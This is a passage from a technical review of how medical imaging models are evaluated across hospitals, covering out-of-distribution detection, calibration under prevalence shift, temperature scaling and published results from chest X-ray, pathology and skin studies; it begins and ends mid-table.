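| Total | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 555 flags (11%) are correct. Staff would review about nine images for each unfamiliar one they found, and 40 unfamiliar images would still get an ordinary prediction.

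Even if a better detector caught all 100 OOD images at the same 95% limit, only 17% of its flags (100 of 595) would be right, because the limit itself produces 495 false alarms. Raising the acceptance rate to 99% would cut the false alarms to 99. If the detector then caught 40 of the OOD images, 29% of its flags would be right, but the other 60 OOD images would be accepted.

The share of flags that are correct falls as OOD images become rarer. With ten OOD images in 10,000 and the same detection rates, about 1% of flags would be right. Evaluators therefore need to estimate how often OOD images arrive, and a hospital has to decide how many checks it can handle. About eight false alarms for each correct flag may be acceptable if a flag only sends the image to a radiologist who would have read it anyway, but may be too many if a flag delays a result or requires another scan.

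The same trade-off applies to models that use tabular patient records. The sepsis model that marks unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" made hourly predictions in six groups of patients in intensive care units and emergency departments. It applied that label to roughly 20% of the time windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. These rates measure how often the model gives no answer, but not how many of the flagged records were unfamiliar. Measuring that would require a definition of which records count as OOD.

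### Results in three medical fields

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detection methods on their three OpenMIBOOD benchmarks, which use brain MRI, cells from tumour samples and frames from gallbladder surgery.

In the tumour benchmark, the covariate shift is a change of scanner. The near-OOD images show cells from other tumour types, some from dogs, and the far-OOD images show cervical and breast cells prepared with different stains. In the surgery benchmark, the covariate shift is smoke from the surgeon's instruments. The near-OOD images show instruments absent from training, and the far-OOD images show bowel polyps and cataract surgery. The table gives the detection AUROC for five of the methods.

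| Images | Highest probability | Energy | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | Mahalanobis, many layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells, covariate shift | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Tumour cells, near-OOD | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Tumour cells, far-OOD | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Surgery, covariate shift | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
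| Surgery, near-OOD | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Surgery, far-OOD | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Brain MRI, covariate shift | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Brain MRI, near-OOD | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Brain MRI, far-OOD | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The output-based scores did badly. Averaged over the near-OOD sets, the highest-probability score had an FPR95 of 92% by the second definition, so catching 95% of the unfamiliar images would have meant flagging 92% of the ordinary ones. *CURE-OOD* found a similar failure in models that predict cancer survival from CT scans. When scanner settings such as slice thickness changed, the energy score had an average AUROC of 0.41. Those models predict risk over time instead of choosing a class, so there is little class confidence for the score to measure.

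In OpenMIBOOD, output-based methods tended to do better on photographs and feature-based methods on medical images, so a method that does well on everyday photographs may be a poor choice for a hospital. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the features of familiar medical images may be closer together because the images vary less and fall into fewer classes, but they leave the explanation open.

The many-layer Mahalanobis method's averages in the table look nearly perfect, but it performed much worse on two of the seven sets of near-OOD tumour images. Those two sets came from the same laboratory and scanner as the training images, and the method's AUROC on them was 0.72 and 0.74. The other five sets came from other scanners or laboratories, and its AUROC on each was about 0.99 or higher. The method mostly detected the change in equipment, which appears in the network's early layers as differences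 in colour and edges. A hospital that wants to detect a new disease on its existing scanner should expect results closer to the two lower figures.

This method also had an advantage that a hospital would lack, because its layer weights were set using examples of OOD images as well as ordinary ones.

The method did no better than chance at detecting moderate smoke in the surgical images, with an AUROC of 0.46. For heavy smoke, which obscured the instruments, the AUROC was 0.84. Moderate smoke was often away from the instrument, in parts of the image that mattered little to a network trained to recognise instruments. Because the instrument was still clearly visible, whether a detector should flag such images depends on the intended use.

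The surgery results are less certain than one might expect from the number of images, because all 427 in-distribution test frames came from one operation. If that operation looked unlike the four used for training, its ordinary frames would get high OOD scores, which could help explain why so many AUROCs fell below 0.5. Similarly, the 251 tumour images came from only five slides.

On chest X-rays, *CLASP* found the same contrast between changes in equipment or population and new disease. Its reference images were adults' X-rays that were either normal or showed pneumonia. Across two pretrained networks, its detector distinguished children's X-rays from the reference images with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00. For adults' X-rays showing findings absent from the reference images, the AUROCs were only 0.57 to 0.66.

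### Marks that detectors miss

Anthony and colleagues found that subtle artefacts are often easier to detect when they resemble the part of the image the classifier relies on. Most detectors showed this pattern, although one might expect an object to be easier to detect the less it resembles anything in the training images. The researchers call this the "Invisible Gorilla Effect", after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

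They tested their 40 detectors on skin photographs with ink marks or colour charts, sorted by colour. Red ink looks more like a lesion than black ink does, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. When the marks had colours unlike a lesion, feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC, while methods based on the network's outputs or last hidden layer lost 1.5 points.

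The photographs with black ink might have differed from those with red ink in other ways, so the researchers recoloured the charts digitally. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the others the average colour of a lesion. Most detectors still did better on the lesion-coloured charts.

An experiment with chest X-rays gives stronger evidence that the classifier's task matters. The researchers trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright on an X-ray, and then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 6.3 points higher for bright squares than for dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the networks, the AUROC was 4.3 points higher for dark squares.

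The Mahalanobis formula may explain why this happens, because it gives less weight to features that vary a lot among the training images. In the skin networks, the features that responded to ink colour tended to be among the most variable, so even a large change in colour added little to the distance. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions from the features narrowed the gap between colours for several methods. Randomly changing the colours of the training images worked less reliably, and a strong version lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

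The larger drop for feature-based methods is not a reason to prefer output-based scores. The best feature-based method still had an AUROC of 0.96 on colour charts unlike a lesion, while no output-based method exceeded 0.77. However, the same feature-based method reached only 0.64 on ink in colours unlike a lesion's. Missing these marks matters clinically, since black and purple ink both made the classifier less accurate. An evaluation should report results separately for each kind and colour of artefact, because a test set containing mainly red ink would make most detectors look better than they are.

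The network a detector is built on can affect its performance as much as the scoring method. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) trained 160 networks on fetal ultrasound images. Some learned to identify the body part shown, and others learned to identify the scanner, the image type or the mother's weight group. Networks trained to identify the scanner were best at detecting images from other hospitals, including lower-quality images from African clinics. Networks trained to identify body parts were clearly best at detecting unfamiliar body parts imaged at the original site. The best detectors of unfamiliar images were not the best at finding the classifier's own errors.

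### Whole-slide pathology

Kahya and colleagues tested out-of-distribution detection on whole microscope slides, which are harder to score than small images because one slide can contain tumour, healthy tissue and inflammation. The in-distribution slides showed the two most common types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

Their detector, ZIO, uses a network pretrained on pathology images and text. For each cancer type, it averages the features of one example slide with those of a written description such as "lung adenocarcinoma". It then flags new slides based on their similarity to the closer of the two averages. The table shows some of the results from using one list of features for the whole slide.

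| OOD slides | Collection | Detection AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides with a different type of stain | PLCO | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| Brain cancer (glioblastoma) | CPTAC | 0.99 | 4.9% |
| Colon cancer | CPTAC | 0.99 | 6.4% |
| Pancreatic cancer | CPTAC | 0.97 | 18.9% |
| Colon cancer | TCGA | 0.97 | 22.4% |
| Breast cancer | PLCO | 0.96 | 27.0% |
| Melanoma | TCGA | 0.95 | 34.1% |
| Uterine cancer | CPTAC | 0.94 | 37.7% |

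Despite an AUROC of 0.94, the detector would accept more than a third of the uterine cancers as lung cancer slides at the usual threshold. FPR95 also varied within one disease. The detector accepted 6.4% of colon cancers from one collection and 22.4% from another, so a result from one source does not reliably predict the result from another.

The labels "near" and "far" did not predict difficulty either. Kahya and colleagues classed colon, breast and pancreatic cancers as near-OOD because they form glands like those in lung adenocarcinoma, and classed melanoma and uterine cancer as far-OOD. Yet the detector accepted more of the far-OOD cancers.

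Differences between collections can't explain all of ZIO's success, because the lung slides came from CPTAC and ZIO also detected colon and brain cancers from CPTAC well. ZIO outperformed 40 existing methods on average. For the CPTAC pancreatic cancers, for example, its FPR95 was 19%, compared with 51% for the Mahalanobis score.

The published figures are averages over 30 random choices of the example slides, but a hospital would choose only once. For uterine cancer, FPR95 had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between choices. How the detector processed the slide sometimes mattered more. When it scored small patches and combined the highest scores, FPR95 for the CPTAC colon cancers rose from 6.4% to 80%.

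The hardest lung test used rare cancers such as small-cell carcinoma. A classifier trained to recognize only the two common types will misdiagnose these patients, so flagging them would be especially useful. ZIO's AUROC was 0.87 for these cancers, compared with 0.97 or higher for non-cancerous lung conditions.

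## Why the three measures can disagree

Disease AUROC depends only on the order of patients' predicted probabilities, calibration depends on their values, and OOD detection uses the inputs but not the diagnoses. A change at a hospital can therefore make one measure much worse without changing the others. The reasons are easiest to see by considering each kind of change separately, although hospitals usually differ in several ways at once.

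### A rarer disease

Suppose researchers train a well-calibrated model where 30% of patients have the disease, and a hospital uses it where only 5% do. Sick and healthy patients each look as they did before. By Bayes' theorem, the correct logit for a patient with image x is:

logit p(x) = log(π / (1 − π)) + log(f_sick(x) / f_healthy(x))

Here π is the prevalence, and f_sick(x) and f_healthy(x) measure how common the image x is among sick and healthy patients. Only the prevalence term changes at the new hospital, falling from −0.847 to −2.944, so every logit the model produces is 2.10 too high. A predicted risk of 50% should be 11%, and a predicted risk of 90% should be 53%.

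*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, gives the same correction for any number of diagnoses. The correction multiplies each diagnosis's probability by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Humpherys and Jones apply it to a hypothetical breast-imaging model, developed where 90% of lesions are "probably benign" and 10% are mildly suspicious. At a clinic where the split is 60 to 40, an output of 70% "probably benign" and 30% mildly suspicious becomes 28% and 72%, which changes the most likely category for the same image.

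An invented model with only two possible outputs, 75% and 12.5%, shows what happens to the measures when prevalence falls from 30% to 5%.

| | Source | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sick patients | 300 | 50 |
| Sick among those given 75% | 210 of 280 (75%) | 35 of 130 (27%) |
| Sick among those given 12.5% | 90 of 720 (12.5%) | 15 of 870 (1.7%) |
| Disease AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
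| O:E ratio | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.156 |
| Brier score | 0.131 | 0.080 |

The AUROC stays the same because the model still predicts a 75% risk for seven in ten sick patients and one in ten healthy ones. The calibration slope also stays at 1, because all the logits are off by the same amount. The Brier score improves even though the model now predicts four times as many cases as occur, because outcomes are less uncertain when the disease is rarer. A constant prediction of 5% would score even better, at 0.048.

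A detector that scores one image at a time has little to work with here. The change in how common an image is at the new hospital follows from the same assumptions:

new frequency / old frequency = p(x) × (0.05/0.30) + (1 − p(x)) × (0.95/0.70)

In this formula, p(x) is the correct probability of disease at the source. The ratio is a weighted average of 0.17 and 1.36, so no input becomes more than 1.36 times as common. Any detector that flags 5% of images at the source therefore flags at most 6.8% at the new hospital. It reaches that maximum only if every patient it flagged at the source was healthy. In a batch of 400 images, that would mean 27 flags instead of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

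A whole batch of outputs contains more information. In the table, the share of patients given an output of 75% falls from 28% to 13%. Saerens and colleagues describe a statistical test that can detect such changes without diagnoses. They trained networks on artificial data with two equally common classes, then applied the test to batches of 1,000 cases. It detected the change in all ten batches at each of eight other prevalences and gave no false alarms in the ten batches with unchanged prevalence. But the test relies on the cases in each class looking as they did before.

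### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one fitted number, T, usually to make overconfident probabilities less extreme. Suppose a two-class model predicts a 90% risk of disease for half its patients and a 10% risk for the other half, but 75% of the first half and 25% of the second have the disease. Its ECE is 0.15. Setting T = 2 changes the predictions to 75% and 25%, which match the observed rates, so the ECE falls to 0.

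The disease AUROC does not change, because the patients stay in the same order. Detection based on the highest probability does not improve either. With two classes, a patient with logit z has a highest probability of:

1 / (1 + e^(−|z|))

In a binary classifier, the highest class probability depends only on how far the logit is from 0. Temperature scaling with T = 2 divides every logit by 2, which halves these distances but keeps them in the same order, so the detection AUROC doesn't change. FPR95 also stays the same if the hospital recalculates the detector's threshold. If the hospital keeps the old threshold, the detector will flag more images. For example, a threshold of 70% has to drop to about 60% to accept the same images as before.

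Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each disease at the source hospital and used the same temperatures at the second hospital. Because their networks score each disease separately, this scaling could not have changed the AUROC for either disease.

Rescaling the logits doesn't affect feature-based detectors, because they use values from before the final layer. It can change how the energy score ranks images, even with two classes. For example, an image with logits of 5 and 5 has an energy of −5.69, and one with logits of 6 and 0 has an energy of −6.00, so the first counts as more unfamiliar. If the hospital halves the logits and recalculates the scores, the energies become −3.19 and −3.05, and the second image counts as more unfamiliar.

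Adding a constant to every logit, as the correction for prevalence does, keeps patients in the same order of disease risk but can change their order when they are ranked by their highest class probability.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Predicted risk | 88% | 27% |
| OOD score (1 − highest probability) | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Logit after subtracting 2.10 | −0.10 | −3.10 |
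| Corrected risk | 48% | 4% |
| OOD score after correction | 0.48 | 0.04 |

Patient A still has the higher risk but now also has the higher OOD score, even though neither image has changed. A hospital that corrects its probabilities for prevalence should therefore either calculate this OOD score from the original logits or retest the detector.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling alone can reverse the order of two inputs ranked by their highest class probability. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with logits of −2, −3 and −3 for one input and 0, −0.1 and −3 for the other. Their highest probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, but with T = 3 they become 0.411 and 0.428. In the first input, both alternatives are moderately close to the leading class. In the second, one alternative is almost tied with it and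 the other is far behind. Raising the temperature brings all the alternatives closer to the leading class, which lowers the highest probability more for the first input.

Rabanser and Papernot seem too optimistic in expecting such swaps to be rare. They reason that two inputs have equal highest probabilities only at isolated temperatures, but a pair can stay swapped at every higher temperature, and swaps can add up as T rises. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), a T of about 15 lowered the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions from 0.841 to 0.789. That is a far stronger correction than most models need, but it shows the effect can be large. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) calculates its main OOD score from unscaled logits and reports the scaled version separately, which is a sensible precaution.

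Other calibration methods can harm the ranking more directly. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), the method with the best overall calibration rounded confidence scores to about ten values. This left many inputs tied, which usually made confidence worse at separating correct from wrong predictions.

### Changes that the final layer ignores

The final layer of a network computes a logit as a weighted sum of the features. Suppose a network has two features and its logit is the first minus the second. An image with features 2 and 1 and an image with features 7 and 6 both have a logit of 1, so the network gives them the same probability. But if the training images all had features between 0 and 3, a feature-based detector should flag the second image.

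In general, if W is the table of weights, h the list of features and b a list of constants, the logits are Wh + b. Adding a change δ to the features gives:

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b + Wδ

If Wδ is zero, the logits stay the same, so the disease AUROC, the calibration and every decision at a threshold also stay the same. A network with far more features than outputs has many directions δ for which Wδ is zero.

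*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two chest X-ray networks with 1,024 features and 18 outputs. Seven outputs had weights too close to zero to have any effect, so there were 1,013 independent directions in which the features could shift without changing any output. The researchers shifted the features of 2,000 X-rays along one of these directions, by three amounts in each network, and no output changed by more than a rounding error. A monitor that compared batches of features raised an alarm all six times, while one that compared five logits never did.

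These were artificial changes to the features, and a new scanner would rarely change the features only in directions that the five logits ignore. When Badea and colleagues altered the images themselves, for example by blurring or rotating them, typically about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in those directions. The other 13% could still affect the predictions. An alarm based on the features is therefore a good reason to check the scanner and image processing, but it is weak evidence that the classifier has become worse.

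The opposite can also happen, because a small change in the features can alter every probability if it lies in a direction the final layer uses. Badea and colleagues made the smallest feature changes that would raise each logit by 0.25, 0.5 or 1. These changes left the AUROC unchanged but altered the calibration. Raising the logit by 0.5, for example, turns a 10% risk into 15.5%. The feature monitor detected five of the six changes in the original networks, but none of the six in two networks of other designs.

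### New labels for the same images

If a hospital changes how it defines a disease but keeps the same patients and scanners, the images do not change. An OOD score calculated from an image doesn't depend on the image's label, so every score stays the same. The model's predictions also stay the same, so even a test on a large batch of them would not detect the new definition.

Measured discrimination and calibration can both get worse when the rule for labelling cases changes. In an invented example, a model predicts whether each of 1,000 patients has pneumonia. The old rule labels cases by what radiologists see on the X-ray, and the new one requires a positive laboratory test.

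| Predicted risk | Patients | Pneumonia, old rule | Pneumonia, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 100 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 50 |
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 60 |
| Disease AUROC | | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| ECE | | 0 | 0.12 |

Whether the model has become worse depends on its purpose and on the accuracy of the new labels. If doctors use it to decide who needs antibiotics, and the laboratory test is the better guide to that, the lower figures are the relevant ones. If the test often misses pneumonia, part of the fall comes from errors in the new labels.

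When annotators disagree, calibration can also depend on how the label is chosen. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the correct answer may then be a spread of plausible answers. Suppose three of five radiologists see pneumonia on each of 100 X-rays, and the model gives each X-ray a 60% probability. If each label comes from one radiologist chosen at random, about 60 X-rays are positive and the model is well calibrated. If the labels come from a majority vote, all 100 are positive and the model's probabilities are 40 percentage points too low.

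Labelling software can also be sensitive to how categories are defined. In *ChestPheNoT* (2026), the CheXpert program for labelling X-ray reports had an F1 of 83.6% on one set of reports and 70.9% on another that used different categories. Other differences between the two sets may also have contributed to the gap.

### A scanner that destroys the signal

A new scanner or a change in scanner software can remove the information that separates sick patients from healthy ones. The disease AUROC then falls to 0.5, but calibration and out-of-distribution detection depend on how the model responds to the uninformative images. The table gives three possibilities for a hospital where 30% of patients are sick.

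| Predicted risk | Disease AUROC | ECE | OOD score from the highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2% for everyone | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 5% or 95%, at random | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

If the limit is 0.25, the detector flags everyone in the top row, where calibration is perfect, and nobody in the other two, where the probabilities are badly wrong. Damaged images can also improve calibration in practice. Badea and colleagues tested 60 combinations of network and image alteration, and ECE rose in 38 and fell in 22.

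A feature-based detector may flag damaged images even when the model is confident about them, but only if the images look unusual. Suppose new software smooths away the thin line that reveals a pneumothorax, so that sick patients' X-rays look exactly like healthy ones. Healthy patients made up 70% of the source data, and now every X-ray looks like one of theirs, so no image becomes more than 1/0.70 = 1.43 times as common. A detector that flagged 5% of images before the change would flag at most 7.1% after it, even though the model can no longer find the disease.

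The hospital would see exactly the same images and model outputs if pneumothorax had disappeared from its patients. It could tell the two cases apart only with diagnoses from another source, such as CT scans.

### Would strong calibration make OOD detection unnecessary?

If a model were strongly calibrated, meaning that it gave the right risk for every possible input, a clinician could act on each probability, and a separate out-of-distribution detector might seem unnecessary.

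A predicted risk is correct only for a particular group of patients. An image that should get a 50% risk at a hospital where prevalence is 30% should get 11% at one where it is 5%. A model that sees only the image gives the same risk at both hospitals, so it can't be strongly calibrated at both.

A model's calibration on ordinary patients also doesn't determine how it handles inputs that never occur among them. Two models could give identical, perfectly calibrated risks of pneumothorax for every chest X-ray, while one gives a knee X-ray a 1% risk and the other 99%. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) makes the same argument and reports tests of OOD detection on patient records, where temperature scaling improved the detection AUROC by at most 1%. It adds that better calibration may help detection in some models, but that nobody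 has proved it does in general.

Adding unfamiliar inputs to the calibration test would help little if they were as rare there as in practice, because ten knee X-rays among 10,000 images can change the ECE by at most 0.001. A clinician also can't tell from a correct probability whether the model was given a usable image. The right probability for a knee X-ray sent by mistake might be 5%, because 5% of such patients have a pneumothorax. The right probability for a good-quality chest X-ray with a faint suspicious line might also be 5%. Only the first patient needs a new image, because a knee X-ray can't show a pneumothorax.

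The measures also become available at different times. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) found that calibration worsened markedly when image classifiers were tested on a shifted dataset. It also notes that checking calibration requires labels, which could be used to measure the model's errors directly. An OOD score is available as soon as the image arrives.

Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, treats calibration on familiar inputs and low confidence on unfamiliar ones as conflicting training goals. Huang reconciles them partly by letting the model decline to answer where its calibration is likely to fail, so even a method designed to improve calibration still includes a step that screens inputs.

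### From results to likely causes

The table compares results at a new hospital with those on held-out source patients. "Flags" is the share of inputs flagged as out-of-distribution at the threshold set on source data.

| Disease AUROC | Calibration | Flags | Likely causes | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | All logits off by about the same amount | Similar | Prevalence shift; small input change that moves all logits equally | Error expected from the prevalence; results by machine and date |
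| Similar | Predictions too extreme | Similar | Overfitting; input change that exaggerates the logits | Calibration slope on source patients |
| Similar | Similar | Higher | Harmless input change; too few affected patients to move the averages | Results for flagged patients alone |
| Lower | Similar | Similar | Patients who are harder to tell apart | Severity and other illnesses at both hospitals |
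| Lower | Worse | Similar | New labelling rule; signs of disease erased from the images | Relabelling under one definition; diagnoses from another test |
| Lower | Worse | Higher | Damaged images; unfamiliar patients | Patients imaged on both machines; results by patient group |
| Lower | Similar or better | Higher | Damaged images that push predictions towards the prevalence | Spread of the predicted risks |

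The flag rate also depends on the detector. If a feature-based detector flags many more images while a detector based on the model's highest class probability flags no more than before, the change in the images may be harmless, or the model may be assigning high probabilities to wrong classes. Distinguishing the two requires labels for some of the flagged patients.

For the pattern in the top row, evaluators can check whether the change in prevalence explains all of the error. If prevalence falls from 30% to 5% and nothing else changes, a model that was well calibrated at the source should have a calibration intercept of −2.10 and a slope of 1. With the 1,000 patients in the two-output example, the 95% confidence interval for the intercept would extend about 0.3 on either side. An intercept of −1.9 would be consistent with the change in prevalence alone, while −1.2 would suggest that something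 else had also changed.

The coronary artery disease model tested in Innsbruck fails this check. The rise in prevalence from 31% to 44% should have given an intercept of about +0.56, but the predictions were too high, so the intercept must have been negative. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects a lung cancer model by adding one constant to its logits, but allows for changes other than prevalence by not assuming that patients with the outcome look the same at both sites, or that patients without it do.

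Unlabelled predictions can't show what caused the change. In the two-output example, 13% of patients at the new hospital got a predicted risk of 75%. That would happen if prevalence fell to 5% and the model worked as before. It would also happen if prevalence stayed at 30% but the share of patients given 75% fell from 70% to 27% among the sick and from 10% to 7% among the healthy. A reference test on 100 randomly chosen patients would find about five sick patients if prevalence had fallen and about 30 if it hadn't.

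Results at both hospitals can also be similar because two changes cancel out. If prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, the correct logits rise by 0.81. If a new scanner raises the model's logits by the same amount, the model's calibration will look perfect until the hospital replaces the scanner or prevalence changes again.

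## What happened when models were tested at new hospitals

When researchers tested models on data from other hospitals, discrimination usually fell. Calibration worsened in some cases, barely changed in others and occasionally improved. The change in AUROC was a poor predictor of the change in calibration.

### Did the best model stay the best?

Zhang and colleagues trained their two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. They then tested the unchanged networks on about 1,800 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection.

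| Disease | Network | AUROC, CheXpert | AUROC, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | ResNet-50 | 0.914 | 0.836 |
| Pneumothorax | DenseNet-121 | 0.935 | 0.810 |
| Pleural effusion | ResNet-50 | 0.932 | 0.855 |
| Pleural effusion | DenseNet-121 | 0.926 | 0.853 |

The AUROC fell by 7 to 13 percentage points, and the networks' ranking on pneumothorax reversed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing models by their source AUROC may favour those that have learned the source's peculiarities.

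The swap is weak evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion is sensible. The CheXpert test set had only 202 images, and at the stated prevalence of 3.5%, about seven showed a pneumothorax. Seven sick and 195 healthy patients make 1,365 pairs, so DenseNet's lead of 0.021 equals about 29 pairs. If DenseNet had ranked one sick patient 29 places lower, the lead would have disappeared. The confidence intervals overlap at both hospitals, so DenseNet may never have been the better network. The researchers also used the same 202 images to choose which version of each network to keep, which probably inflated the source AUROCs and made the fall in Boston look larger than it was.

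Zhang and colleagues looked for a cause in heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. DenseNet's heat map centred on the upper right lung in 15 of its 18 confident and correct detections of pneumothorax, and in all eight of its confident false alarms. They suspect that many of CheXpert's pneumothoraces followed the insertion of a catheter on the right side, and that DenseNet therefore learned to rely on that area. ResNet's heat maps were more varied, and it made four confident false alarms. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

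They also separated out 149 Boston X-rays that showed no disease other than the two being studied. Calibration was mostly worse on these simpler images. Most sick patients in CheXpert had several findings at once, so an X-ray with a single finding was less like the training data. Removing complicated patients from a test set can therefore make it differ more from the training data.

*A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, a study of skin lesions, also found that the models' ranking changed on 15,172 images from another collection. The model that ranked fourth at the source came first, and the one that ranked first came second. The source scores ranged only from 0.664 to 0.700, so they were probably too close to rank the models.

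Those scores are balanced accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right for each diagnosis, averaged over the diagnoses. Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 25 percentage points on the new collection, although the AUROC there was still 0.80 to 0.84. The paper attributes the drop to the decision rule, because the mix of diagnoses differed between the collections. But balanced accuracy gives every diagnosis equal weight, so a different mix would not lower it by itself, and the images or the labels must have differed too.

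### Temperatures from the source hospital

Zhang and colleagues fitted a temperature for each network and disease on the same 202 CheXpert images. All four temperatures were below 1, so scaling made the predictions more extreme. The table shows the results in Boston. Confidence means the highest probability the network gave to any answer.

| Network and disease | T | ECE before | ECE after | Confidence when wrong, before | Confidence when wrong, after |
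|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50, effusion | 0.746 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 72.1% | 76.4% |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 79.1% | 81.9% |
| DenseNet-121, effusion | 0.764 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 70.2% | 74.1% |

The researchers emphasise that confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four cases, but it must rise whenever the temperature T is below 1. Dividing the logits by such a T moves them further from 0, which raises the confidence of every prediction except one of exactly 50%. Scaling never moves a probability across 50%, so the same predictions stay wrong and their average confidence rises. With T = 0.8, a wrong prediction made with 80% confidence becomes one made with 85% confidence. The same would have happened at Stanford, and even if scaling had made the calibration perfect. Similarly, a temperature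 above 1 always lowers confidence on errors, even when it makes calibration much worse.

Hospitals can use a model's confidence on its errors to judge how convincing its mistakes will look, but not whether a temperature was a good choice. The ECE results are more useful, and the source temperatures did not clearly improve the ECE for any network or disease in Boston. Those temperatures may have been poor estimates to begin with, since each one for pneumothorax depended on about seven patients with the disease.

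Before scaling, ResNet's calibration also improved for pneumothorax, with ECE falling from 0.080 at the source to 0.022 in Boston, but worsened for effusion, with ECE rising from 0.100 to 0.181. Zhang and colleagues think the higher prevalence of pneumothorax in Boston (5.9%) offset the network's underconfidence. Chance probably also inflated the source ECE, because 202 images spread over 15 bins leave few in each. The labels may partly explain the result for effusion. The researchers counted uncertain findings as positive in training but left 133 X-rays with an uncertain effusion out of the Boston test, which would tend to make the predictions too high.

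Source results may also be a poor guide for choosing a calibration method. *MVC-Bench* (2026) applied seven methods to each of eight vision-language models and ranked the methods by ECE on source data and on external data. For most of the models tested on retinal disease, the two rankings were unrelated or tended to be reversed. The rankings stayed similar under some of the milder shifts, but not consistently.

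### Do models that rank well also calibrate well?

Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested eight foundation models, which are large networks trained on many images for general use. Seven were made for pathology, and the eighth, CLIP, was trained on everyday images and their captions. Koyun trained only a simple final layer for each network, using between 1% and 100% of the labels in six collections of tiles, which are small squares cut from microscope slides. Koyun ranked the models in each collection by AUROC and by ECE after temperature scaling.

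With all the labels, models that discriminated better also tended to be better calibrated. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. With 1% of the labels, there was no detectable relation, as the correlation was −0.24 (confidence interval −0.54 to 0.36).

With 1% of the labels, CLIP had the worst AUROC and the best ECE in three of the six collections. In one of these, which has seven classes of breast tissue, it put 92% of the test tiles in the same class. Its predictions were well calibrated largely because they contained little information about any particular tile, so choosing by ECE alone could select a nearly useless model. Choosing by AUROC alone could select a badly calibrated one, since the model with the highest AUROC on a collection of lymph node tiles (0.982) came seventh of eight on calibration.

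The 1% results need some care because 1% of the labels meant seven tiles in the smallest collection and 2,620 in the largest. Koyun also fitted the temperatures on full-sized validation sets, which supplied at least 90% of all the labels used in these runs. The contrast was even stronger without temperature scaling, though, with correlations of −0.46 at 1% and 0.47 at 100%.

A more serious limit is that the contrast depends on regularisation, a setting that keeps the final layer's weights small. When Koyun strengthened it in three of the collections, the contrast reversed. CLIP and two other models also received images whose colours were not standardised as their developers specify, which may have affected their rankings. The results show that the two rankings can differ, but not which of these models is best calibrated in general.

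### When more training labels made calibration worse

Koyun also tested whether extra labels from the source improve calibration elsewhere. One set of tests used lymph node tiles from five hospitals that defined tumour the same way. Koyun trained the final layer on one hospital's tiles and tested it on another's, for all 20 ordered pairs of hospitals. Going from 1% to 100% of the source labels lowered the ECE at the new hospital by 0.149 on average, and raised it in only 10 of 160 combinations of model and hospital pair.

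Another set of tests also changed the task. For example, Koyun trained models to tell two kinds of bowel polyp apart, then tested them on finding tumour in lymph nodes. Training with more source labels raised the ECE in 28 of these 32 combinations. One model's ECE rose from 0.243 to 0.462, and its AUROC with all the labels was 0.487, about the same as guessing.

Koyun then grouped all 192 combinations by their AUROC on the new data.

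| AUROC on the new data | Combinations in which more source labels raised the ECE |
|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | 88% |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | 88% |
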